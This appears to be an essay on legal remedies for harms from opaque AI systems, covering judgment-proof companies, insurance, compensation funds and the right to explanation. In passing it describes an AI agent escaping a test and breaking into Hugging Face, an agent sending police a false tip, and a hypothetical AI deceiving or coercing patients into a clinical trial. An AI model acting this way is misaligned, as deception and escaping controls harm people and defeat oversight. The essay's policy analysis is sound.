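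Together the bids come to about 5 per cent of the $1 billion at which investors valued the company in 2023. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2024 that Google had paid about $2.7 billion to license Character.AI's technology and rehire its founders, and much of that money went to shareholders. A start-up's value can therefore leave the company, or disappear, before any claimant gets to court.

Families with unresolved claims against Character.AI may be unable to pursue them against its buyer. The company asked to sell its assets "free and clear of all liens, claims, interests, and encumbrances" (*Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026)). The contract that Smirks and Pangs signed in November, when its bid was $10 million, also required a court finding that the buyer was not liable for "any user interactions" before the sale closed (Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges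 on moving chats without further consent*). If the court agrees to such terms, the models will keep operating under a new owner, while claims over past conversations will stay with what is left of the old company.

Those claimants would normally be paid only after secured lenders and the costs of the bankruptcy, and would share what is left with other creditors. Suppose $40 million is left, the company owes its suppliers $50 million, and families prove claims worth $150 million. The suppliers and families each get 20 cents on the dollar, so a family with a $5 million claim receives $1 million. The real figures could be better or worse. The early filings that Bot Mutiny reviewed did not address how the lawsuits would be treated. Liability insurance might add something, and a family may be able to sue Google, which has the money to pay.

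State attorneys general told the court that any sale must deal with child safety, age checks and privacy, and reserved the right to object, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). Such conditions could protect future users, but they wouldn't add money to the fund for past ones.

The bankruptcy is better evidence about compensation than about incentives. These records don't show that having little to lose made Character.AI less careful. But the company was losing $8 million a month, so it had no spare money for precautions, and bankruptcy limited what it could lose by skipping them.

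### Requiring assets, or reaching richer companies

Legislators can respond to judgment-proof companies in several ways. None requires explaining a particular output, but each depends on someone knowing something else about the system or the company behind it.

| Remedy | What someone has to know |
|---|---|
| Minimum assets | Roughly how large the loss could be |
| Liability for parent companies and investors | Who can control the company's precautions |
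| Compulsory insurance | How likely and how large the loss is, and how precautions change it |
| Punitive damages after minor incidents | How strongly a minor failure predicts a disaster |
| Safety rules | Which precautions work |

The simplest remedy is to bar companies from running dangerous systems unless they could pay for an accident. If the company in the example had to own $100 billion, it would buy the precaution. But very few companies could meet that requirement, and some of those it excluded would have done more good than harm. Shavell mentions a chemical plant that could cause several million dollars of damage but has an expected loss of only $100,000. A firm that doesn't own millions might still be willing to pay $100,000 to run the plant. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) shows that the best requirement is therefore always lower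 than the full harm. For AI, a high requirement would also leave the most powerful models to a few very large technology companies.

Courts could instead make parent companies and large investors pay. Shavell thinks this works to the extent that they have money at stake and can control what the injurer does. A cloud-computing company that owns a third of an AI lab and supplies its chips could insist on better testing, but a pension fund with a small stake could not and would probably sell its shares. A lab could avoid the rule by raising money only from investors who have little to lose.

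### Compulsory insurance

If the law made the company in the example buy full cover, the result would depend on whether the insurer could verify the precaution. If it could, it would charge about $100 million without the precaution and almost nothing with it, so the company would spend $50 million to save $100 million. If it could not, it would have to charge the same either way, and the company would have no reason to take any precaution. The company would then be even less careful than it was without insurance, when it had $10 billion of its own at stake.

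Even this second result has the advantage that the company runs the system only if the benefits are worth the $100 million a year it pays to run it. Shavell therefore favours compulsory insurance when insurers can observe care, but thinks an asset requirement may be better when they cannot. Paying the premium also slightly worsens the problem, because it leaves the company with less to lose.

Insurers do not need to explain a risk to price it. A car insurer does not know why a particular driver will crash, but it can learn from millions of past drivers. It can also set conditions it can check from outside, such as a locked garage. An AI insurer could similarly ask about test results, backups, and which accounts an agent can open. This should work for frequent, modest losses, such as an agent deleting a customer's files, but insurers have no record to use for disasters that have never happened.

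Shared errors are the other difficulty. Suppose 10,000 businesses each buy $1 million of cover, and each has a 1 per cent chance of a claim this year. If their failures are independent, the insurer can expect about 100 claims and will almost never see more than 140. It can collect $100 million in premiums and keep another $40 million in reserve. If all 10,000 use the same model and fail together, the expected cost is still $100 million, but the insurer has a 1 per cent chance of owing $10 billion this year.

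Some insurers have decided not to cover the risk. Since January 2026 Verisk, whose standard wording many American insurers use, has offered optional clauses for general business policies, which exclude claims arising from generative AI. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked regulators for permission to exclude AI claims from some of their policies, although AIG said it had no plans to use the exclusions at that time.

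These exclusions matter most for small deployers. A furniture shop whose agent wipes a supplier's records may have no way to pay except through its insurance, and may not find out about the exclusion until it makes a claim. The exclusions also mean that no insurer is checking whether the shop's agent has backups. If the law requires insurance that nobody will sell, it effectively bans the system. A ban may be right for a system with a real chance of causing $100 billion of damage, but it would be odd to leave that decision to insurers, who may refuse cover simply because they lack data.

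### Who ends up paying for the insurance

Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, objects to expanding liability even when insurance is available, because many victims already have their own cover, such as health insurance. Suppose a robot injures a woman, and her health insurer pays $70,000 of her $100,000 loss. If the robot's maker is strictly liable, the maker's insurer has to cover the whole $100,000. The maker's customers pay for that through higher prices, on top of their own health premiums. Geistfeld concludes that strict liability could leave the people it is meant to protect worse off, unless the safety gains are worth more than the extra insurance costs.

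This argument is strong for ordinary injuries to customers. It is weaker when the victim is a stranger, who gets the protection without paying the higher price, or when the victim has no health insurance. Health insurers can often reclaim what they paid from the person responsible, which reduces the duplication but adds legal costs. The argument applies least to disasters, since few people have insurance that would cover the collapse of a payment system or a long power cut.

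### A mutual insurer for AI labs

If ordinary insurers lack the knowledge to price AI disasters, the labs could insure one another. In *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, Trout, Kvist and Dattani (2026) propose a mutual insurer, one owned by its customers. It would enforce safety standards, have members review one another's incidents and pay for shared safety research. They argue that courts are too slow and poorly equipped to do this, and that most lawsuits end in a settlement negotiated by lawyers rather than an expert investigation of what went wrong. Kvist and Dattani helped found a company that insures AI agents, so they have a commercial interest in insurance as a solution.

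Suppose eight labs like the one in the example each agree to put their full $10 billion behind the others. A disaster at one lab would now cost the group $80 billion, so the $50 million precaution saves the group $80 million a year. The lab that has to buy it still saves only $10 million, but the other seven together save $70 million, so they have good reason to require it for membership. They also employ some of the few people who could tell whether it works.

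American nuclear operators have a similar arrangement. After the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, they set up an institute to inspect one another's plants, and the industry's mutual insurer considers the institute's ratings when it sets premiums.

The proposal has several difficulties. Labs that use similar methods might suffer the same failure at once, leaving nobody to pay. They would also have to show their worst mistakes to fierce competitors. Members might agree on lenient standards because strict ones would slow them all down. The labs with the most to hide would have the least reason to join, so the proposal probably needs a law requiring membership or equivalent cover.

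### Punitive damages for near misses

In 2024, Gabriel Weil proposed collecting money before a disaster, while the company can still pay. Courts would award punitive damages, which go beyond compensation, when an AI system causes a modest harm that could easily have been an uninsurable catastrophe. In one of his examples, an AI system running a clinical trial cannot recruit enough patients honestly, so it deceives or coerces people into joining, and some become ill. The illnesses are expensive but not catastrophic, yet a system that deceives people to finish one task might do something far worse when given another.

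In the example of the $10 billion company, victims could never collect $90 million of the $100 million expected annual loss. Suppose the system also causes three minor incidents a year, all with the same cause as the possible disaster. If a court adds $30 million to the damages for each incident, the company faces the full $100 million. It will then buy the precaution, provided the precaution also prevents the minor incidents.

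Making a company pay for a disaster that has not happened is an ingenious idea, but it would be hard for courts to apply. A judge or jury would have to estimate the probability and size of an unprecedented event from one small failure. If a jury put the annual risk at 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 1,000, the damages would be roughly ten times higher. If the system is opaque, the court may also be unable to tell whether the small failure and the feared one have the same cause.

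A company could respond to the threat of punitive damages by training its model to avoid the failures that lead to lawsuits. That would reduce the damages it pays without necessarily making a disaster less likely. The proposal also works only if a victim has a claim. When Anthropic's agent sent the Philadelphia police a false tip, nobody suffered a loss, so nobody could have sought punitive damages.

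American law would probably have to change first. Courts usually award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, and in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. If each incident did $1 million of damage, an extra $30 million in punitive damages would be 30 times the compensation.

### The Price-Anderson Act

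Congress faced the problem of uninsurable disasters in 1957, when companies were unwilling to build nuclear power stations without a limit on their liability. The Price-Anderson Act limited their liability and, in exchange, set up a fund for victims. In 2024, Congress renewed the Act until the end of 2065.

Each site with a large reactor must carry $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more than that, every operator in the country contributes up to about $166 million per reactor, with a limit of about $25 million per reactor in any year. With about 95 reactors, the insurance and contributions total roughly $16 billion. After a $5 billion accident, for example, insurers would pay the first $500 million and the operators would owe about $47 million per reactor, which they could pay over two years.

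In the US, liability for a nuclear accident ends when the compensation fund runs out. Congress has promised to consider what else victims need, but it has not committed a specific sum. The fund could easily be too small. In 2016, Japan's government expected compensation for the Fukushima disaster to reach 7.9 trillion yen, then about $70 billion.

Victims sometimes still have to prove fault. Operators give up the defence that they were not at fault only if the Nuclear Regulatory Commission declares an accident an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence", and it decided that Three Mile Island was not one. Insurers still gave evacuated families money for living expenses within days, and eventually spent about $71 million on claims and legal costs. But people who blamed later illnesses on the accident had to prove that it caused them. A federal appeals court rejected ten test claims in 1999 because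 the claimants could not show they had received a large enough dose of radiation.

The Act weakens deterrence a good deal. An operator whose carelessness causes a $16 billion accident contributes the same amount per reactor to the second layer as a careful operator. The insurance also covers any supplier that might be liable, so a company that makes a faulty valve pays the victims nothing. The prospect of losing its reactor is still a serious deterrent to an operator, and operators have a reason to watch one another. But the system relies heavily on the Commission, which licenses every reactor and can shut one down.

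An AI fund modeled on the nuclear one would have fewer contributors. Ten labs promising $166 million each would raise only $1.7 billion. Each would have to promise about $1.6 billion to match the nuclear fund.

### The vaccine injury programme

The US vaccine injury programme addresses frequent small losses rather than one enormous one. In the early 1980s, lawsuits over the whooping cough vaccine drove several manufacturers out of the market, and officials feared shortages. Congress responded in 1986 by creating a no-fault scheme, which began in 1988. People who believe a vaccine injured them file claims against the government, and officials called special masters decide those claims.

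The most useful feature of the US vaccine injury compensation program for opaque systems is a table that lists the injuries covered for each vaccine and how soon they must appear. If someone goes into anaphylactic shock within four hours of a tetanus vaccine, for instance, the special master presumes that the vaccine caused it unless the government proves another cause. The claimant does not have to explain what happened in her body. Someone whose injury is not in the table has to prove that the vaccine caused it, but not that anyone was careless or that the vaccine was defective.

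The programme pays its awards from a tax of 75 cents per dose for each disease that a vaccine prevents, so the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine carries a tax of $2.25. By 2025 it had decided about 25,000 claims, compensated roughly 12,000 of them and paid out more than $5 billion. About 60 per cent of the awards came from settlements in which the government did not accept that the vaccine was responsible. Congress capped compensation for pain and suffering at $250,000 in 1986 and has not raised the cap with inflation. Claims have often taken years, although Congress wanted decisions within 240 days.

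The vaccine injury compensation programme weakens deterrence even more than the Price-Anderson Act does. A manufacturer whose vaccine injures twice as many people as a competitor's pays the same tax per dose. Claimants can reject an award and sue the manufacturer, but in *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011) the Supreme Court held that they cannot sue over a vaccine's design. Incentives to improve the design therefore come mainly from competition and from regulators, who approve vaccines and monitor them afterwards.

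A legislature could write a similar table for some uses of AI. It might presume that a dosing model caused any serious bleed that occurred within a week after the model chose a dose well above the standard chart, and pay victims from a small charge on each prescription. Unlike the flat vaccine tax, the charge could be higher for models with worse records, which would restore some of the incentive to improve them. But a developer may replace its model before anyone has collected enough data to write the table, whereas researchers can study a vaccine for decades while its formula stays the same.

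### Harm that leaves nobody to pay or to sue

A government can compensate far more people than a company can, because it can tax and borrow. But some losses could damage the government and its courts as well. Kahn cites an Axios report that executives at OpenAI and Anthropic have privately planned for the aftermath of a large-scale incident, most likely a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet, or even power and water. If such an outage lasted long enough, victims might struggle to file a claim, let alone collect on one. If an AI system killed everyone, no one would be left to sue, so a developer's expected liability for human extinction is zero under any liability rule, however likely extinction is.

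Some rules therefore have to apply before the harm occurs. A regulator can make precautions a condition of running a system. If a company ignores them, the regulator can punish it while it can still pay. Suppose the law requires the $50 million precaution in the example, inspectors catch one violation in ten, and the fine is $1 billion. Skipping the precaution now costs the company $100 million a year on average, so it complies, even though it could not have paid for the disaster.

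Shavell warns that regulation is limited because the regulator has to choose the right precaution. Opacity makes that choice harder, because nobody can derive the right safeguards from how the system works. Shavell adds that regulation does not charge companies for the remaining risk, so they may still run too many dangerous systems.

A regulator can still enforce some precautions without knowing why AI agents behave as they do. It can require developers to test agents on isolated computers, keep logs, check new models for dangerous abilities and stop a test when an agent escapes. Stopping the test might have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face.

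## Decisions for which compensation cannot replace reasons

Suppose a city uses an opaque AI system to decide 10,000 claims for disability benefit a year, and 98 per cent of its decisions are right. It refuses 3,000 claims, 120 of them wrongly, and wrongly grants another 80. It refuses Amina's claim without giving her a reason. A year later, an audit finds all 120 wrongful refusals, and the city pays those people what it owed them, with interest.

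During that year, Amina knows only that her refusal has a 4 per cent chance of being a mistake. If it was a mistake, the money may arrive after she has lost her flat. If the refusal was correct, she gets nothing from the audit and never learns whether the problem was her health, her savings or a box she left blank. The other 2,879 people whom the city rightly refused are in the same position. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) separates compensating for a harm, which is all the city has done, from stopping, correcting and preventing it.

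The example also assumes that the city can find its own mistakes. An auditor who checks the decision against the file won't notice that the file lists a savings account Amina closed in March. Amina would notice, but only if someone told her that the account was the reason for the decision. According to *Enlightenment 4.0* (Sozialministerium, 2025), a manual for businesses from Austria's social affairs ministry, people often need an explanation before they can claim compensation at all.

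### Why some decisions may require reasons

One argument for giving Amina reasons is that the city holds public power over her. She can't take her claim to a rival city, and the officials who refuse it act on behalf of all its residents, including her. MINT Research's *Legitimacy, Authority, Democracy, Explanation, in Oxford Studies in Political Philosophy* summarises Seth Lazar's view that people must be able to know about and challenge the power that governs them, and that opaque systems may make this impossible. This is a strong reason for the city to publish and defend its rules. It is less clear that the city must also give a reason for each refusal, since voters could judge the system from published rules and audits.

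Another argument is that money can't repay some losses. US federal law offers people wrongly imprisoned by federal courts up to $50,000 for each year they served, or up to $100,000 for each year on death row, but paying this compensation doesn't entitle the government to imprison whomever it likes. Courts do, however, imprison people on juries' unexplained verdicts, although in Europe, since *Taxquet*, the accused must be able to understand the verdict. So when a loss would be irreparable, the person needs a chance to contest the decision before it takes effect, but the irreparability alone doesn't show that she is owed a reason.

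American courts have applied this idea to benefits. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court held that New York could not stop a recipient's welfare payments without first giving her its reasons and a hearing. A later hearing and back pay were not enough, because she might have nothing to live on while she waited. Six years later, in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, the Court allowed the government to stop disability benefits before a full hearing, partly because recipients are not always poor. Even then, the government told claimants its reasons and let them reply in writing before stopping payments.

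### Vredenburgh's right to explanation

Kate Vredenburgh's *The Right to Explanation* (2022) argues that people need reasons to contest decisions and change course. Vredenburgh, a philosopher, calls the interest at stake "informed self-advocacy". It includes having a say in the rules, planning one's life around them, and holding decision-makers to account for mistakes. She thinks people can reasonably demand that an institution protect this interest if it has power over them and they cannot realistically avoid it, as with courts, welfare offices and lenders.

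One of Vredenburgh's examples is Kyle Behm, who applied for several low-skill jobs he was qualified for and was rejected for all of them. A friend told him that he had scored "red" on a personality test. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, saw that the test might be discriminatory and complained to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. Vredenburgh argues that most people, who don't have a lawyer in the family, could have the same evidence and not realise that anything was wrong, because nobody had told them why the employer thought the test was relevant.

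Her right to an explanation covers the relevant rule, the main reasons for having it or applying it, and what people generally have to do to satisfy it. It doesn't usually extend to the decision-maker's motives. It is therefore a right to justification at least as much as to explanation.

An Australian programme for recovering welfare payments shows how useful it can be to know the rule behind a decision. Its software spread each person's annual income evenly across the year. If a fruit picker earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year and nothing for the other half, the software would treat her as having earned A$1,000 every fortnight, and her truthful reports of no income would look like lies. Once campaigners publicised the method, people could work out why their debts were wrong without anyone explaining their individual notices.

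But that software did simple arithmetic, whereas a neural network may have no rule that anyone can state so briefly. Vredenburgh suggests using a simpler model that imitates the complex one and has rules people can read, a technique she considers cheap. Such a model can be misleading. Suppose it agrees with the system in Amina's city on 90 per cent of claims, but all 1,000 disagreements are about claims that the city refused. The simple model's rules would then fail to account for a third of the refusals, and Amina could not tell whether hers was one of them.

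Vredenburgh accepts that some systems may be too complex for this approach. When the stakes are high and an institution imposes harms or withholds entitlements, she would rule out any opaque system that left people unable to understand how to comply with the rules. She would be more flexible about benefits people compete for, such as jobs, as long as everyone was equally well informed. She also wants institutions to provide free experts, because claimants with full-time jobs can't be expected to master the rules of every office they deal with.

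### Whether a fresh decision would be enough

Someone could reply that Amina doesn't need a reason, only a new decision by someone else. If an official looks at her claim from scratch, it doesn't matter why the software refused it.

This would help, but it works badly without reasons. Suppose officials review all 3,000 refusals and are right 95 per cent of the time. They correct 114 of the 120 wrongful refusals, but they also wrongly grant 144 of the other 2,880 claims. The city has paid for 3,000 reviews and now has 150 errors instead of 120. Now suppose everyone gets a reason, and 100 of the people wrongly refused and 300 of the others appeal. With the same accuracy, officials correct 95 refusals and wrongly grant 15 claims, which leaves 40 errors. These numbers are invented, but reasons should help people with grounds for an appeal to come forward and discourage those without. As Vredenburgh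 points out, an appeals process is of little use to people who can't tell whether they should appeal.

A second official may also repeat the mistake if she sees the same incomplete file. Amina can't send the missing letter from her doctor if she doesn't know that it's missing. If the second official explains her decision, Amina does receive a reason, but later. That might be a good compromise when the stakes are modest and the review is quick.

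Other philosophers doubt that there is a general right to an explanation. Brett Karlan and Henrik Kugelberg argue that such a right is often unnecessary, unfeasible or poorly targeted, according to MINT Research's *Paper in Philosophy and Phenomenological Research* (2025). *Explanation and The Right to Explanation* (Taylor 2023) argues that the explanations people want may be impossible to extract from automated systems, and recommends judging those systems by their outcomes. Outcomes are a good test of whether the city should use its system at all, but they don't help Amina decide what to do next.

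### What the law requires

An Austrian phone company refused a customer, known as CK, a contract costing 10 euros a month after an automated check by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet. Her credit score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025). An Austrian court held that the agency had broken the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) by not giving her "meaningful information about the logic involved". A second court, which had to enforce that ruling, asked the Court of Justice of the European Union what the agency had to do to comply.

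In February 2025 the Court of Justice answered that the agency must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, in a form she can understand (datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring* quotes the passage). A complicated formula would not be enough, but telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be. If the agency claims trade secrecy, it must show the information to a court or regulator, which decides how much she may see.

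An opaque system could meet this standard, because a company can rerun it with different data. But several answers may be true, and the company can choose which one to give. Suppose CK would have passed if she had earned 200 euros more a month, or if she had lived in a different postcode. If the company mentions only her income, it tells her something true and useful but hides the factor she would be most likely to challenge.

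This GDPR right covers decisions made solely by automated means. Article 86 of the AI Act also applies when a person makes the decision on the basis of an AI system's output. The deployer must give the affected person "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 86*). She has this right if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and she considers that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. The right covers most of the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including credit scoring, hiring and access to essential public services, but only where other EU law doesn't already provide it.

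Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, when the Act became generally applicable. The amendments that the EU adopted in July (published on EUR-Lex) did not change that date, but they postponed to 2 December 2027 the rules that determine which of these systems count as high-risk. In a presentation reproduced in the Council of the European Union's *Omnibus VII* (2025), the European Commission had told member states that Article 86 would have no practical effect in the meantime, because no system would yet be high-risk. The amendments also largely exempt systems already in use by December 2027 unless their design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030. If Amina lived in the EU and her city had launched its system in 2026, she might have to wait until August 2030 to use Article 86, although the GDPR could help her sooner if no person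 was involved in the decision.

The European consumer organisation BEUC wants regulators to interpret Article 86 in line with the *Dun & Bradstreet* ruling. BEUC's *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) argues that an explanation should let people recognise a breach of the law, such as a failure to supervise the system properly, and complain about it. BEUC also wants deployers to explain significant decisions without being asked. That seems sensible, since someone who doesn't know an AI system was involved is unlikely to ask.

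Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, an American lender that turns down a consumer must already give her the specific principal reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. Saying that her score was too low isn't enough. The official commentary on the rule requires the lender to give the actual reasons, even if their connection with creditworthiness is unclear to the applicant. In the commentary's example, the reason is the age of her car, and the lender doesn't have to explain why that matters or justify using it.

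The commentary also suggests how to find the reasons in a traditional scoring system, which awards points for each factor. The lender can compare the applicant's points with the average for people who only just passed, and list the factors on which she fell furthest short. A neural network may not award separate points for each factor. If it refuses people only when they have both a new job and a large car loan, changing either fact would reverse the decision, and neither is the main reason. A lender could truthfully list both, but with hundreds of interacting factors, a short, accurate list may be hard to produce. This is probably part of what Amodei meant when he called opacity a legal blocker in mortgage lending.

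### State v. Loomis

In 2013 police in Wisconsin accused Eric Loomis of driving the car used in a shooting. He denied it, but pleaded guilty to trying to flee an officer and to driving a car without its owner's consent. Before sentencing, a program called COMPAS rated him as highly likely to reoffend. The judge mentioned the rating when sentencing him to six years in prison. COMPAS's developer, Northpointe, kept the formula secret, so neither Loomis nor the judge knew how the program had weighed the information about him.

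In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's Supreme Court upheld Loomis's sentence. It reasoned that he could check the answers and criminal records that went into the score, and that the judge would have imposed the same sentence without it. But it barred judges from using such scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. They may use them for other purposes, such as deciding whether someone can be safely supervised in the community, provided the score doesn't determine the decision. Reports containing a score must also include warnings that the formula is secret, that it relies on data about groups, and that some studies suggest it may overstate the risk posed by members of minorities. A judge who considers a score must give independent reasons for the sentence.

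This protects defendants less than it appears to. A judge who has seen "high risk" can nearly always find something in a criminal record to support a longer sentence, and nobody can tell whether she would have chosen that sentence without the score. The warnings include no guidance on how far she should discount it. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, wrote that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS had been a significant problem. The court could have reduced this problem, unlike a neural network's opacity, by ordering disclosure.

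The four sets of duties ask for different things:

| | What the person is owed | Must it be what actually produced the result? | Must it show that the result was right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR after *Dun & Bradstreet* | How the company used her data | Yes | No |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The AI system's role and the main elements of the decision | Probably | Unclear |
| US credit notices | The principal reasons for the refusal | Yes | No |
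| *State v. Loomis* | Reasons for the sentence apart from the score | No | Yes |

A lender can therefore comply by giving its actual reason, even if that reason is poor, and a Wisconsin judge can comply by giving a good reason that did not affect the decision. Amina would want a reason that was good and that actually affected the decision.

### Reasons written by an AI

Suppose the city responds to complaints by having a language model write a letter for each refusal. Amina's letter says she can walk 200 metres without help. She or a tribunal can check this against her medical report. If the report gives 20 metres, the justification fails, however the system actually reached its decision. If it gives 200 and the rules set the limit at 50, the refusal is justified.

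The letter would not satisfy a duty to give the actual reasons, because the system may have refused her claim over her savings. The city would first have to test the letter by rerunning the claim with a shorter distance, just as an employer would have to test its generated reasons.

The city might answer that judges don't have to pass any such test. An appeal court asks whether a judge's reasons are sound in law and fit the evidence, not whether they led to her decision. But judges' reasons come with other protections. A judge has to step aside if she has a stake in the case, and she hears both sides before she decides. Courts also care whether she did the thinking herself. In *Cojocaru v. British Columbia Women's Hospital* (2013), a trial judge had copied 321 of the 368 paragraphs of his judgment from one side's submissions. The Supreme Court of Canada did not set the judgment aside for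 the copying alone, but said it would have if the copying showed that he had not considered the issues independently. An official who approves 200 AI-written letters in an eight-hour day has less than two and a half minutes for each, so she would struggle to show that she had considered any of them.

Courts sometimes reject an official's reason because it isn't the real one. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the US government said it wanted to ask about citizenship in the census to help enforce voting rights. The Supreme Court accepted that the evidence could support asking the question, but sent the decision back because the stated reason appeared to be "contrived". The Court stressed that the case was unusual and that officials may also have unstated reasons. But a city invites the same criticism if it uses a language model to produce a reason for refusing a claim after its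 system has already refused it.

One way to make generated reasons more useful is to hold the city to them. American courts have applied a similar rule to government agencies since *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), generally upholding a decision only on the grounds the agency gave when it made it. If Amina proves that she can walk only 20 metres, the city should have to reconsider her claim, and shouldn't be able to defend the refusal by bringing up her savings. This would give the city a strong incentive to make sure its letters match its system's decisions. It could also encourage the city to list every possible ground for refusal, so a tribunal would have to insist on the main ones.

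### Interpretable models in criminal justice

Duke University law professor Brandon Garrett and computer scientist Cynthia Rudin would require criminal justice systems to use "glass box" AI, meaning models whose calculations people can follow. The Regulatory Review's *The Dangers of AI in the Courtroom* summarises their argument that judges, jurors and lawyers need to understand any AI that affects someone's liberty, and that the government should have to prove a compelling need, such as national security, before it uses opaque AI. They also deny that this requirement would reduce accuracy, citing research in which opaque models did no better than simple ones on criminal justice tasks.

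The evidence on predicting reoffending supports them. Rudin and other colleagues had earlier built a model that predicts whether someone will be arrested within two years. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and for anyone with more than three. On data from Florida, this was about as accurate as COMPAS. Both were wrong about a third of the time, which is a good reason to give neither much weight.

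With such a model, Loomis could have seen exactly what counted against him. He had objected that COMPAS considered his sex, but the court could not establish how it did so. The rules above use sex openly, so a defendant could argue about whether they should. But understanding a rule doesn't always help someone change the result. For example, a 19-year-old man can't change his sex and can only wait to get older.

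The objection about accuracy is stronger for tasks such as face recognition, which nobody can reduce to three rules. A less accurate system could lead the police to more innocent people. In 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in front of his family after facial recognition software wrongly matched his driving licence photo to a shoplifter. They held him for about 30 hours. The city later paid him $300,000 and agreed not to arrest anyone based on a match alone. An explanation of the match might have helped him, but checking where he was on the day of the theft would probably have helped more. When a system only suggests a suspect, the police can be required to find independent evidence before they act. But when its score is itself the ground for detaining someone, the defendant may have nothing else to challenge.

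An interpretable model may leave fewer people with an uncorrected mistake even when it is less accurate. Suppose Amina's city could replace its opaque system, which is right 98 per cent of the time, with an interpretable one that is right 95 per cent of the time, and that wrongful refusals would rise from 120 to 300. If clear reasons helped 80 per cent of those 300 people win on appeal, 60 wrongful refusals would remain, compared with 72 under the opaque system if only 40 per cent of the 120 won. But 180 more people would have gone without money while they waited, and the city would make more wrongful grants, which nobody appeals. If the mistakes put people in a cell instead of delaying their payments, winning on appeal would not give back the days they had spent there.
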